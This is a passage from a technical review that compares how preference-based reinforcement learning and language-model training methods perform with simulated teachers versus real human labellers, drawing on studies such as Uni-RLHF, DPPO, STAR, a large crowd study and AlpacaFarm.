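The study compared this weighted model with the standard model and a history-only model, which took earlier steps into account but weighted all steps equally. The same learning algorithm, IQL, then trained an agent on each model's rewards.

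### A tie that became a lead

The table shows average scores over eight runs, with four data sets in each row. For locomotion and mazes, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successes.

| Tasks | Standard, scripted | Standard, human | History-only, scripted | History-only, human | Weighted, scripted | Weighted, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
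| Locomotion | 79.6 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Mazes | 26.3 | 20.2 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Robot arm | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

In the mazes, the weighted model beat the standard one by 23.7 points with scripted labels and by 29.2 points with human labels, so its lead was about 1.2 times as large with people. It was ahead on all four maze data sets with both kinds of labels.

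On locomotion, its lead over the standard model grew from 0.5 points with scripted labels to 21.3 with human labels. The retained gain is 43, but only because the simulated lead was close to zero. The history-only model was 5.5 points ahead of the weighted model with scripted labels but 12.7 points behind it with human labels. A developer who had only the scripted results would have chosen the history-only model for locomotion.

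On the robot arm, the weighted and standard models were within two points of each other with both teachers, a gap too small to show which is better.

The weighted model scored about the same or slightly better with people on locomotion and mazes, while the other two got worse. One reason may be that the scripted teacher adds up the true rewards with equal weight, as the standard model assumes, whereas people don't judge that way. In one maze comparison, the scripted teacher preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal but lying on its back, while the human labeller preferred the other clip.

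The labellers were the researchers, who knew the tasks well and followed written criteria. For Hopper, they were to mark down a clip with an unsteady landing even if the robot had travelled further. This rule suits a model that can put most of its weight on one bad moment, and that model might have done less well with labellers who had other instructions. But the labellers couldn't favour one model in individual answers, because the queries were random and all three models learned from the same answers.

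The researchers also compared pairs of trained maze agents without knowing which model each had been trained with. Over 40 sets of comparisons, they preferred the agents trained with the weighted model, which agreed with the benchmark's scores.

A bug in the benchmark also affects the maze scores, and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* left these mazes out because of it. The recordings come from robots heading for a different goal each time, but the test always uses the same goal. When the researchers corrected this, IQL's score on one of the medium-sized mazes fell from 62.0 to 1.5, even though it was learning from the true reward. The bug affects all reward models and both teachers, so the comparison between them may still be fair, although the task is not the one the benchmark was meant to set.

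### Crowd workers and three learning algorithms

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, repeated the comparison with people who had no stake in the result. They hired about 100 crowd workers, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, and controlled the quality of their labels in several ways:

- Each worker got a description of the task and the standard to judge by, along with five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained.
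- The researchers mixed in some comparisons that they had already labelled themselves, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on these.
- They checked labels while the work was going on and rewrote the task description where workers had misunderstood it.

In a trial on a driving task, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy significantly, and with both in place the labels agreed with the researchers' own 98% of the time. The answers therefore came from non-experts who had shown that they judged much as the researchers did, and an unfiltered crowd could give different results.

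Yuan and colleagues trained the standard reward model and a transformer model patterned on the weighted one. They passed each model's rewards to three offline learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC), which differ mainly in how they keep the agent from straying beyond the recorded behaviour. The table shows the transformer model's lead over the standard model, calculated from their average scores. A minus sign means the standard model did better.

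| Tasks | Algorithm | Lead with scripted labels | Lead with crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | −3.8 | −4.2 |
| Locomotion | CQL | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Locomotion | TD3BC | −11.5 | 19.9 |
| Mazes | IQL | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Mazes | CQL | 16.3 | 13.1 |
| Mazes | TD3BC | −6.8 | 1.7 |
| Robotic hand | IQL | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Robotic hand | CQL | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Robotic hand | TD3BC | 2.8 | 3.8 |

In four of the nine rows, the standard model did better with scripted labels and the transformer model did better with crowd labels. Only the change for TD3BC on locomotion is large enough to call a reversal with any confidence, and it comes from several data sets rather than one or two lucky results. The transformer model beat the standard model on two of the nine locomotion data sets with scripted labels and on seven with crowd labels.

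In the mazes with CQL, the better method in simulation was still better with people, but its lead shrank, for a retained gain of 0.80. Most of the other leads are only a few points in either direction and could easily be chance, since each score averages three runs.

Overall, though, the rows agree with the 2023 results. In seven of the nine, switching from scripted labels to human ones improved the transformer model's performance relative to the standard model's. On locomotion with TD3BC, the standard model lost 23 points after the switch, while the transformer model gained eight. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer model captures key events in a way closer to human judgement.

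But with IQL, the standard model scored almost the same on locomotion with crowd labels (73.3) as with scripted labels (73.7). How much the score drops with human labels can therefore depend on the algorithm that learns from the model's rewards, so the results of testing a reward model on human labels with one algorithm may not hold for another.

Yuan and colleagues also compared crowd labels with scripted ones on five Atari games and three driving tasks. Crowd labels gave higher average scores in all five games. The difference was large in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and negligible in Pong (18.6 against 18.5). In the driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels and 63% with scripted ones. These tests used a single method, so they can't show whether one method's lead over another holds up with real people.

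### One recording, opposite results

The two studies contradict each other on whether the weighted model beats the standard one with human labels. Both trained agents with IQL on the same four recordings of Hopper and the two-legged Walker. The weighted model scored 21 points higher than the standard one in the 2023 study, but the equivalent model scored 15 points lower in Yuan and colleagues' study.

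Most of this disagreement comes from one recording of a partly trained Hopper:

| Study | Teacher | Standard model | Transformer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Transformer* | Scripted | 62.8 | 94.2 |
| *Preference Transformer* | Researchers | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Scripted | 70.1 | 64.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers | 87.1 | 22.7 |

In the 2023 study, this one recording accounts for 86% of the weighted model's lead on locomotion tasks with human labels. On the two Walker recordings, the weighted and standard models scored within two points of each other.

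The two studies disagree even when the teacher in both is a script that applies the same rule. With scripted labels, the transformer model was 31 points ahead in one study and six behind in the other. Differences between the researchers' answers and the crowd workers' may explain part of the disagreement with human teachers, but something other than the teacher must also contribute, such as the programs, the settings, the choice of queries or luck.

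A third team's results support this. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, which introduced DPPO, reports results from training the weighted model on this recording with the 2023 human labels, again using IQL. The average was 59.7, compared with the original 84.5, and the five runs varied widely.

It is therefore still unclear whether weighting improves a reward model trained on human answers for locomotion when IQL trains the agent. The evidence that it helps is stronger for TD3BC, where the change from scripted to crowd labels appeared on most data sets. To settle the question for IQL, one team would have to train both models on both sets of human answers with the same program.

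### Learning from preferences without a reward model

DPPO drops the reward model altogether. It trains the policy to act more like the segments that people preferred and less like the ones they rejected. The method first measures how far a policy π is from a segment A:

d(π, A) = the average difference, over the steps of A, between the action π would take and the recorded action

If a person preferred A to B, the policy then gets the score

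log( exp(−d(π, A)) / [exp(−d(π, A)) + exp(−λ d(π, B))] )

The score rises as the policy moves closer to A and further from B. If λ were 1, the score would depend only on the difference between the two distances, so a policy could drift away from both segments without lowering its score. With λ below 1, such drifting lowers the score.

A few hundred human answers cover only a small part of a recording. DPPO therefore first trains a network to predict people's choices and uses its predictions to label many more pairs. It penalises the network for predicting a strong preference between two clips that overlap almost completely, since a person could hardly tell them apart.

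The researchers compared DPPO with the weighted reward model, which they combined with either IQL or CQL. They used the human labels from 2023 where these existed and labelled the other tasks themselves. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Tasks | Weighted model with CQL | Weighted model with IQL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| Robotic hand | 25.0 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
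| Kitchen | 13.2 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

DPPO also led with scripted labels. The combination with IQL scored about as well with scripted labels as with human ones, so DPPO's retained gain over it is probably near 1. The combination with CQL did much worse with scripted labels, so DPPO's retained gain over it is below 1. The scripted scores appear only in a chart, which is too coarse for exact ratios.

DPPO also kept its lead as the number of human labels varied, beating the combination with IQL at every number tested on two Hopper recordings. With 200 labels, the IQL combination's agent learned to stand still on one of the recordings. Testing several numbers of labels comes closer to measuring feedback efficiency than testing only one.

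The size of DPPO's lead depends on which paper's baseline result one uses. On the four locomotion recordings that both papers include, DPPO averaged 85.0. The weighted model with IQL averaged 70.2 in the DPPO paper's rerun and 83.7 in its original paper, so the lead is either about 15 points or about one. The DPPO paper used only 100 of the 500 available labels for one of the four recordings, which might explain part of the discrepancy. The two baseline results differ by as much as many of the effects in this section, which is a good reason to compare scripted and human results only within a study.

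Several teams have reused the 2023 labels because they are public and free. Most recordings took the original researchers no more than ten minutes each to label, and the slowest took one to two hours. Reuse makes human tests much more common but less independent. If those few labellers judged Hopper's landings in an unusual way, every paper that used their labels would have the same quirk in its data.

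### Human tests on different tasks

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also relied on these labels. It addresses two problems that arise when labels are scarce.

One is overconfidence. The usual loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between a preferred segment and a rejected one, so the model always has a reason to exaggerate the difference. STAR instead trains the model to give the person's choice a probability of 1 − ε. The loss is then lowest when the two segments' total rewards differ by

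log( (1 − ε) / ε )

which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. This amounts to assuming that the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability ε.

Agents also tend to overestimate the value of actions they have rarely tried. STAR computes a second, more cautious estimate from actions in the agent's stored experience and keeps the policy close to one based on that estimate. On a running task, two earlier methods overestimated the value of their behaviour by 25% and 32%, and STAR by 7%.

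Bai and colleagues tested STAR with a scripted teacher on six tasks in which the agent acts during training. Averaged over the tasks, STAR reached 94% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN, 53% for PEBBLE and 43% for SURF. STAR's score was about 35% higher than MRN's.

For human labels, they switched to the offline tasks from 2023 and to other rivals:

| Tasks | Weighted model | IPL | DTR | STAR |
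|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 83.7 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 91.5 |
| Mazes | 49.4 | 16.7 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| Robot arm | 74.7 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 77.0 |

STAR came first on locomotion and mazes and second on the robot arm, behind IPL, which, like DPPO, avoids training a separate reward model. Bai and colleagues report that STAR improved on earlier methods by an average of 29.7% on locomotion and mazes, but its lead over DTR, the strongest of them, was only 3% on locomotion and 5% on mazes. DTR tries to favour actions with high predicted rewards while staying close to the best recorded behaviour.

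STAR led by 35% with a scripted teacher and by a few per cent with people. These figures don't show that switching to people reduced its lead, because the tasks, the rival methods and the way the agent learns also changed. MRN, its closest rival in simulation, wasn't tested on human labels.

Bai and colleagues collected their own human answers, using 50 queries for each skill to teach simulated robots to march, prowl, do a backflip and jump high. They report no baseline for these skills, so the demonstrations show only that STAR works with people, which is the lowest of the four levels.

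In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor compared their method, SDP, with the same baseline, PEBBLE, for both simulated and human teachers. SDP first trains the reward model on random behaviour labelled with low rewards. It then lets the agent practise briefly before the first query, so that people don't spend time comparing clips of the same random behaviour. To keep the comparison fair, they also gave PEBBLE the random behaviour, but without the low rewards.

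With a simulated teacher and 48 comparisons, SDP's final score on the Cartpole-swingup task was 534, compared with 226 for PEBBLE. SDP also beat PEBBLE in a test with 16 people. Twelve of them taught Cartpole-swingup and seven taught a simpler task, Pendulum-swingup, including three who taught both.

How much of the gain remains with people is unknown. PEBBLE's scores with people appear only in a chart, and the human runs on Cartpole used a network four times as wide as the one in the simulation. Pendulum-swingup wasn't part of the simulated benchmark. Filling this gap would take little effort, because it only requires running a simulated teacher under the settings of the human test.

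There is some reason to expect SDP's advantage to carry over well, because much of it comes from a step that happens before the teacher is involved and so can't be affected by human mistakes. That step requires only that people and the benchmark agree that random movement is bad. They very probably agreed in the human test, since Muslimani and Taylor showed participants examples of good and bad behaviour and told them to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher.

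The researchers found no significant difference in SDP's scores between participants with and without a background in computer science. With only seven or twelve people per task, though, the test could detect only very large differences. It also covered only SDP's own scores, but the retained gain depends on SDP's lead over PEBBLE.

### Teachers who comment or advise

In the studies discussed so far, people compared clips. Researchers have also used both simulated teachers and real people to test two methods from interactive learning, in which people guide an agent as it learns a game.

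Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, started from the fact that an agent can use the same advice in several ways:

- **Action biasing:** the advice makes the agent more likely to choose an action but doesn't change what it has learned about that action.
- **Control sharing:** the agent sometimes follows the teacher's choice instead of its own.
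- **Reward shaping:** the advice counts as extra reward.
- **Q augmentation:** the advice changes the agent's estimate of how much reward an action will eventually bring.

Their adaptive method learns which of the four to use. It keeps a running score w for each and picks one at random for every game, favouring those with higher scores. After a game that earned a total reward R, it updates each score by

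w ← w + τ × s × (R − w)

where τ is a learning rate and s is larger for ways of using advice that would have led to similar actions in that game. One game can therefore provide evidence about all four.

The simulated teacher had two settings: how often it gave advice and how often the advice was right. In a small version of Pac-Man, with advice on 10% of steps and 80% of it right, the adaptive method learned clearly faster than any of the four methods alone. When advice came on only 1% of steps, the methods hardly differed.

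Ten volunteers then taught the agents, and each learning curve averages 50 runs. The adaptive method again did best in Pac-Man. Action biasing and control sharing also beat the other two methods, as they had with a simulated teacher that advised at every step and was right 55% of the time. The order of the methods was therefore the same in this game with people as in simulation. Yu and colleagues present the results as learning curves, so it isn't clear how much of the gain remained.

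In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, human teachers helped less than simulated ones. With a simulated teacher that advised on 1% of steps and was right 80% of the time, all the methods learned faster than an agent with no teacher. People advised about as often, but with their advice each of the four single methods did only slightly better than an agent with no teacher. Yu and colleagues think the pole's constantly changing position put a heavy load on people and caused them to make errors.

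Their own simulations make this plausible. When the simulated teacher advised at every step but was right only half the time, action biasing, reward shaping and Q augmentation did far worse than no teacher, and control sharing never learned the task. Raising the accuracy to 51% made reward shaping slightly better than no teacher. A benefit this sensitive to accuracy will be hard to predict from a simulation unless the developer knows how accurate people are at the task.

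In Pac-Man, people's advice helped more than the oracle's when both were given early in training. Yu and colleagues offer the same explanation that Cederborg and colleagues gave for policy shaping, which is that the oracle rejected every winning strategy except its own. The same study therefore found people more helpful than simulated teachers in one game and apparently less helpful in another.

*Newtonian Action Advice* tested a method for learning from spoken instructions such as "go left". After an instruction, the agent keeps moving in the advised direction for a while, as a pushed object would, and then returns to its own policy. A person therefore doesn't have to repeat the instruction at every step, and can immediately see the agent follow it.

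The method earned more reward than policy shaping with simulated teachers, and this advantage held up with human participants. Participants also found it less frustrating to teach. Label savings and learning curves don't measure frustration, and simulated teachers don't feel it. But people who are frustrated with an agent may answer carelessly or stop early, which could affect how much feedback a project gets.

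## How the gap changes as the learner improves

Most human tests report one score per method, which can hide a gap that opens or closes during training. The teacher's task changes as the agent learns. At first, both clips in a comparison may show a robot flailing on the floor. Later, both may show it walking well, and a human teacher has to spot a small flaw, while an oracle can rank these pairs as easily as the early ones.

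In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) followed one method through training with both an oracle and a large crowd.

### Fifty votes for every label

The Apple researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run. For each task, one agent learned from the crowd, one from the oracle and one directly from the true reward. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. The crowd and the oracle each labelled 1,000 pairs of clips in ten rounds of 100, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000.

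In each round, the crowd judged 200 pairs of clips, with 50 people judging each pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded the pairs labelled "cannot tell", at most 27 per round, and drew 100 of the rest at random to train the reward model. They repeated the draw ten times to see how much the choice of pairs mattered.

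In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements, an average of 138 each. No study in Muslimani and Taylor's survey had nearly as many participants.

At first, the agents had no information about their task and all behaved identically, so the crowd and the oracle judged the same pairs of clips in the first round. After that, each agent's behaviour depended on its teacher's earlier answers, so the two teachers judged different clips.

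### An early lead for people and a late one for the oracle

The table shows normalised returns, averaged over ten runs. The first row comes from a separate test in which agents trained for 20,000 steps on the first round of labels alone.

| Part of training | Stand, people | Stand, oracle | Walk, people | Walk, oracle | Run, people | Run, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
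| Steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| All 500,000 steps | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

After one round, people's labels had produced better agents on all three tasks. The score of 1.01 for running means that the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward for the same short time. Both agents were probably still beginners, so the score doesn't mean that the robot could run.

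People's early lead didn't last. Over the first 190,000 steps, the two teachers' averages differed by at most 0.02 on every task. After the last round of feedback, the agents taught by the oracle pulled ahead by 0.35 for standing, 0.11 for walking and 0.07 for running.

A study that stopped at 190,000 steps would have found almost no difference between the teachers. This matters because tests with people are often shorter than simulated ones, as in Muslimani and Taylor's Cartpole-swingup experiments.

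### Whether good behaviour is harder to judge

Metcalf and colleagues think that people can't guide an agent as well as the simulated teacher can once the agent's behaviour is close to what they asked for. The reward model then learns too little about good behaviour to score new examples of it correctly.

Other research makes this plausible. Mu, Luan and colleagues (*S-EPOA*, 2024) showed people pairs of clips and found that their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference in reward between the clips shrank. Metcalf and colleagues used a common rule for choosing queries, which picks the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differ most. Mu, Luan and colleagues also proved, under simplified assumptions, that this rule favours pairs with small differences in reward.

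The models predict preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is most sensitive to errors in estimated reward when the two clips' total rewards are equal. Suppose one model overestimates the difference in reward by 1 and another underestimates it by 1. If the clips are equally good, the models predict a 73% and a 27% chance that the first clip is preferred. If the first clip is better by 3, they predict 98% and 88%. The predictions differ much more for the equally good clips, so the learner selects that pair for the teacher to compare.

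The proof assumes the models' errors are equally large for all clips, but a real reward model probably makes larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour. Two clips with equal rewards can also look different, so a small difference in reward doesn't always make a pair hard to judge.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, give another reason why clips become hard to tell apart. Each new policy is usually a small update of the previous one, so the two behave similarly. Their method trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of earlier policies. It also learns from the pairs people couldn't decide between, so that it can ask about clearer ones. In experiments with legged robots, DAPPER needed fewer queries than earlier methods, though repeatedly training from scratch takes more computing.

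Developers can also build this difficulty into a simulated teacher. Mu and colleagues' teacher answers at random when the returns of the two runs that the clips came from differ by less than a set fraction of the agent's recent average return. If the fraction is 20%, this threshold is 20 when the agent averages 100 and 160 when it averages 800. With this teacher, their method, which chooses pairs that are both uncertain and likely to differ clearly in quality, beat PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME on most tasks.

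### Why people agreed more as training went on

If the late pairs were harder, one might expect people to disagree about them more. In fact, they agreed more. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where observed agreement is how often two people who judged the same pair gave the same answer. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If chance agreement were 30%, for example, this would mean that two people gave the same answer 37% of the time at first and about 62% of the time at the end.

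Metcalf and colleagues write that labelling becomes "challenging" as the agent improves. This seems to conflict with their other interpretation, that the rise in agreement suggests labelling becomes easier, possibly because more pairs contain one clearly better clip.

Most pairs could become easier to judge while the most useful ones become harder. The learner draws its clips from the agent's stored experience, so a late pair might contain a recent clip of the agent walking well and an old clip of it falling. People would agree on which is better, but their answer wouldn't help the agent improve its walk. By the eighth round, walking and running had about as many pairs with low agreement as with high agreement, so average agreement could rise and still leave many hard pairs.

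This explanation doesn't work well for standing, the task with by far the largest late gap. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most standing pairs, and they called fewer and fewer of them equal. The crowd's labels also matched the oracle's slightly more often in the last rounds for standing and running. The match got worse only for walking.

On the standing task, people may instead have shared a standard that differed from the benchmark's reward, though Metcalf and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Over all of training, the crowd's labels matched the oracle's least often on this task, even though people came to agree with one another about most pairs. In *Residual Reward Models*, too, most volunteers preferred the same lower-scoring clip in some comparisons.

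Majority voting would make such a shared standard more influential. Suppose each of 50 people independently picks the oracle's choice 60% of the time. The majority then picks it about 92% of the time, if a coin decides tied votes. If each person picks it 40% of the time, the majority picks it about 8% of the time. Voting removes most random mistakes, but it also makes the labels follow a slight shared preference almost every time.

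A project that asks one person about each pair would therefore get labels with more random mistakes than the ones in this study, but where people tend to disagree with the reward, its labels would match the reward more often than a crowd's. It would also need far fewer judgements. Metcalf and colleagues' schedule called for about 100,000 judgements per task to supply each run with 1,000 labels.

### What happens after the last answer

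The gap appeared only after people had stopped answering. The reward model stayed fixed from step 190,000, and the agent trained on it for another 310,000 steps. During that time, the agent could discover behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, and no new answers would correct the mistake. The mistake could have come from labels in any of the ten rounds, so the timing of the gap doesn't show that the last labels were the worst.

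Researchers could test whether difficult late pairs cause the gap by using human labels for the first rounds and oracle labels for the rest, then reversing the order. If they do, replacing only the late human labels should close most of the gap. Another useful test would be to keep collecting human labels until training ends.

The scores also don't measure some of what people might care about. In Metcalf and colleagues' pictures of the agents that people taught, the one meant to walk is running, with both feet off the ground, and it is hard to tell whether the one meant to run ever leaves the ground. Yet walking had the highest late score of the three tasks with human labels.

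The late gap may also depend on how much the finished agent relies on the learned reward. This may be one reason human labels worked about as well as scripted ones in MENTOR, where Zhou and colleagues tested the finished agent without the policy that had learned from the labels. The questions may also have stayed fairly easy, because people could compare proposed goals by their distance from the final goal instead of judging the quality of a movement.

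### Why early human labels worked better

In the first round, the crowd and the oracle gave the same label to 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Agreement was lowest for running, but the two teachers produced agents of almost the same quality. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that human and scripted labels don't have to match closely for agents to perform similarly. This conclusion is safer for early than for late training, since the running agents had barely begun to learn.

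People, unlike the oracle, labeled some pairs as equal in this round. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties made the human labels more useful, much as simulated ties did on Quadruped in B-Pref.

They also tested whether labels on which people agreed strongly would be better still. Using the first round's answers, they trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, on 100 random pairs and on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement:

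| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

High-agreement pairs gave worse results than random ones for standing and walking, and the small difference for running could be chance. With high-agreement pairs, people's labels also no longer did better than the oracle's on standing and walking. One reason may be that selecting for agreement removes pairs that people consider about equal, and with them the ties that seem to have helped.

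Variety may matter too. For standing and walking, a random set scored higher than both of the other sets, but it should have scored between them if labels simply became more useful as agreement rose. Pairs with an obvious answer may resemble one another, for example because one robot is upright and the other is on the floor, in which case the learner would get the same information from many of them.

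The test was not very strong. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest- and lowest-agreement groups shared 27 pairs. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so most of the highest-agreement group was still contentious. The test also covered only the first round, so it can't show whether selecting labels by agreement would help later, when people agree more.

### When the same action earns different feedback

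People who praise or criticise an agent may also change their standards as it improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked crowd workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In its first two attempts, it was bad (it crossed the forbidden squares), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the best path). In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. Average feedback on the first step of that attempt was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. People therefore tended to reward the same step if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to punish it otherwise.

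MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback with the advantage function,

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent does now

An action worth 5 points has an advantage of 3 when the agent's usual choices are worth 2, but an advantage of −3 once those choices are worth 8. The model doesn't fit the experiment perfectly. It predicts roughly neutral feedback for a dog that repeats its alright behaviour, but people punished that dog.

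A simulated teacher with a fixed standard gives the same action the same feedback throughout training. A method developed with such a teacher could learn well from people at first, then misinterpret their criticism as their standards shift. Earlier studies also found that people give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot experiment in which an older method, TAMER, could unlearn behaviour because it didn't allow for this decline. Their method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour, so it allows for praise fading as the agent improves. Comparisons between clips are probably less vulnerable to shifting standards, because people judge the clips against each other.

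### What the crowd study says about choosing methods

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated teachers to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter. They add that conclusions from simulation are likely to hold for people until the final round of feedback, but may not hold afterwards.

Their results support the narrower claim that this method learned about equally well from people and from the oracle while feedback was still arriving. They criticise earlier researchers for testing only their own new method with people, but they also tested only one method with people, so it is unclear whether a part that helps with an oracle also helps with people.

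The method was PEBBLE with an addition called REED. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) introduced REED, which first trains part of the reward model to predict what will happen after each action. This requires no labels, so the model can learn from everything the agent has done. The model then needs people's answers only to learn which outcomes they prefer.

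With an oracle, REED improved PEBBLE's normalised return on the walking task more when labels were scarce. It raised the return from 0.21 to 0.66 with 50 labels, and from 0.74 to 0.86 with 500.

In the crowd study, replacing the oracle with people lowered REED's score for walking by 0.06 over all of training. If the same change left PEBBLE's score unchanged, a REED lead of 0.12 would shrink to 0.06, for a retained gain of 0.5. If it lowered PEBBLE's score by 0.12, the lead would grow to 0.18, for a retained gain of 1.5. These figures are only illustrative, because the crowd study used 1,000 labels, but they show how much the retained gain depends on the change in the baseline's score.

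In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a study with 18 users to examine how people and simulated teachers choose between clips and how the resulting agents behave. Each user took part in only one condition, so differences between users could easily obscure a small difference between teachers.

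## Language models as simulated annotators

Nobody has a reward function for a helpful reply or a well-written letter, so researchers who train language models on preferences often use another language model as the simulated teacher. They show it an instruction and two answers, tell it what makes an answer good, and ask which is better.

A language model predicts what people would choose and can be wrong, whereas a scripted oracle is right by definition. The model may also have biases that people don't share, such as a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first. Researchers have fitted simulations of reading times and mouse clicks to measurements of people, but they don't usually do this with language models used as annotators.

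### How AlpacaFarm imitated a crowd

The Stanford researchers who built *AlpacaFarm* wanted to know whether such a teacher could rank training methods as people would. They began with a single prompt to GPT-4, but its answers were much more consistent than a crowd's. They then added two kinds of human variability:

- **Differences between annotators:** they created 13 simulated annotators by using several language models and varying the prompts and examples.
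- **Inconsistency within an annotator:** they reversed 25% of the choices used for training.

Without the reversals, the pool agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%). With the reversals, the pool's agreement works out to about 58%. A thousand training labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

The human annotators were the 16 of 34 tested crowd workers who agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70% of the time.

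### The same methods with simulated and human feedback

Every method started from the same small model, which had already learned to follow instructions. The annotators compared pairs of its answers to 10,000 instructions, and the methods learned from these comparisons in different ways:

- **PPO**, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the model on a reward model learned from the comparisons.
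- **Best-of-1024** writes 1,024 answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.
- **Expert iteration** trains the model on answers picked in that way.
- **Binary FeedME** trains the model on the preferred answer in each pair, without a reward model.

The win rate is how often annotators preferred a model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Both the training labels and the win rates came from simulated annotators in the simulated column and from people in the human column.

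| Method | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human | Gain over starting model, simulated | Gain, human | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 | – | – | – |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 | −0.1 | −6.4 | – |

The four methods ranked in the same order with people as in simulation. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because each has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Expert iteration may have kept all of its gain or none. Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation but made the model clearly worse with people.

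*AlpacaFarm* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results, where 1 means an identical order. This figure includes systems the researchers hadn't trained, from an untuned model with a human win rate of 6.5% to GPT-4 with 69.8%. Almost any annotator could rank those two correctly. Without such systems, the correlation is 0.94, which means the two rankings of the remaining six models differ only in the order of one adjacent pair.

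This is still some of the best evidence that a simulated teacher can identify the better method. But the methods all learn from the same number of randomly drawn pairs, so it can't show whether a reduction in feedback from choosing which pairs to label would hold up with real people.

### Why noisier labels predicted people better

When a method exploits the reward model's mistakes, the predicted reward keeps rising while people like the answers less. This over-optimisation occurred with human labels and with the noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. With that prompt's labels, best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, whereas with people the order was reversed.

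Agreement with people on individual labels is therefore a poor test of a simulated annotator. One GPT-4 prompt used alone agreed with people 68% of the time, more often than the pool did, yet a developer who relied on one consistent prompt could have chosen the wrong method. This supports simulating human mistakes, at least for comparing methods.

The noisy pool's labels were poor training data for a model that people would use. When people judged the results, PPO trained on these labels had a win rate of 43%, slightly below the starting model, compared with 50% for PPO trained on the single prompt's labels and 55% for PPO trained on human labels. The best training settings also differed between simulated and human feedback, so a method chosen in simulation may need retuning for human feedback.

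### Choosing which answers to compare

Much of the work since then tries to reduce the number of comparisons. The largest claimed saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they had a model write 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks then predicted which answer in each possible pair an annotator would prefer, and the system requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the model did as well as one trained with a standard method on 200,000. Extrapolating from this, they expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

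The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collects all its labels on answers from the starting model, whereas the new one keeps updating the model and collects labels on its latest answers. Asghari and colleagues also tested continuous updating with randomly chosen pairs, and report that updating and choosing pairs each bring large gains.

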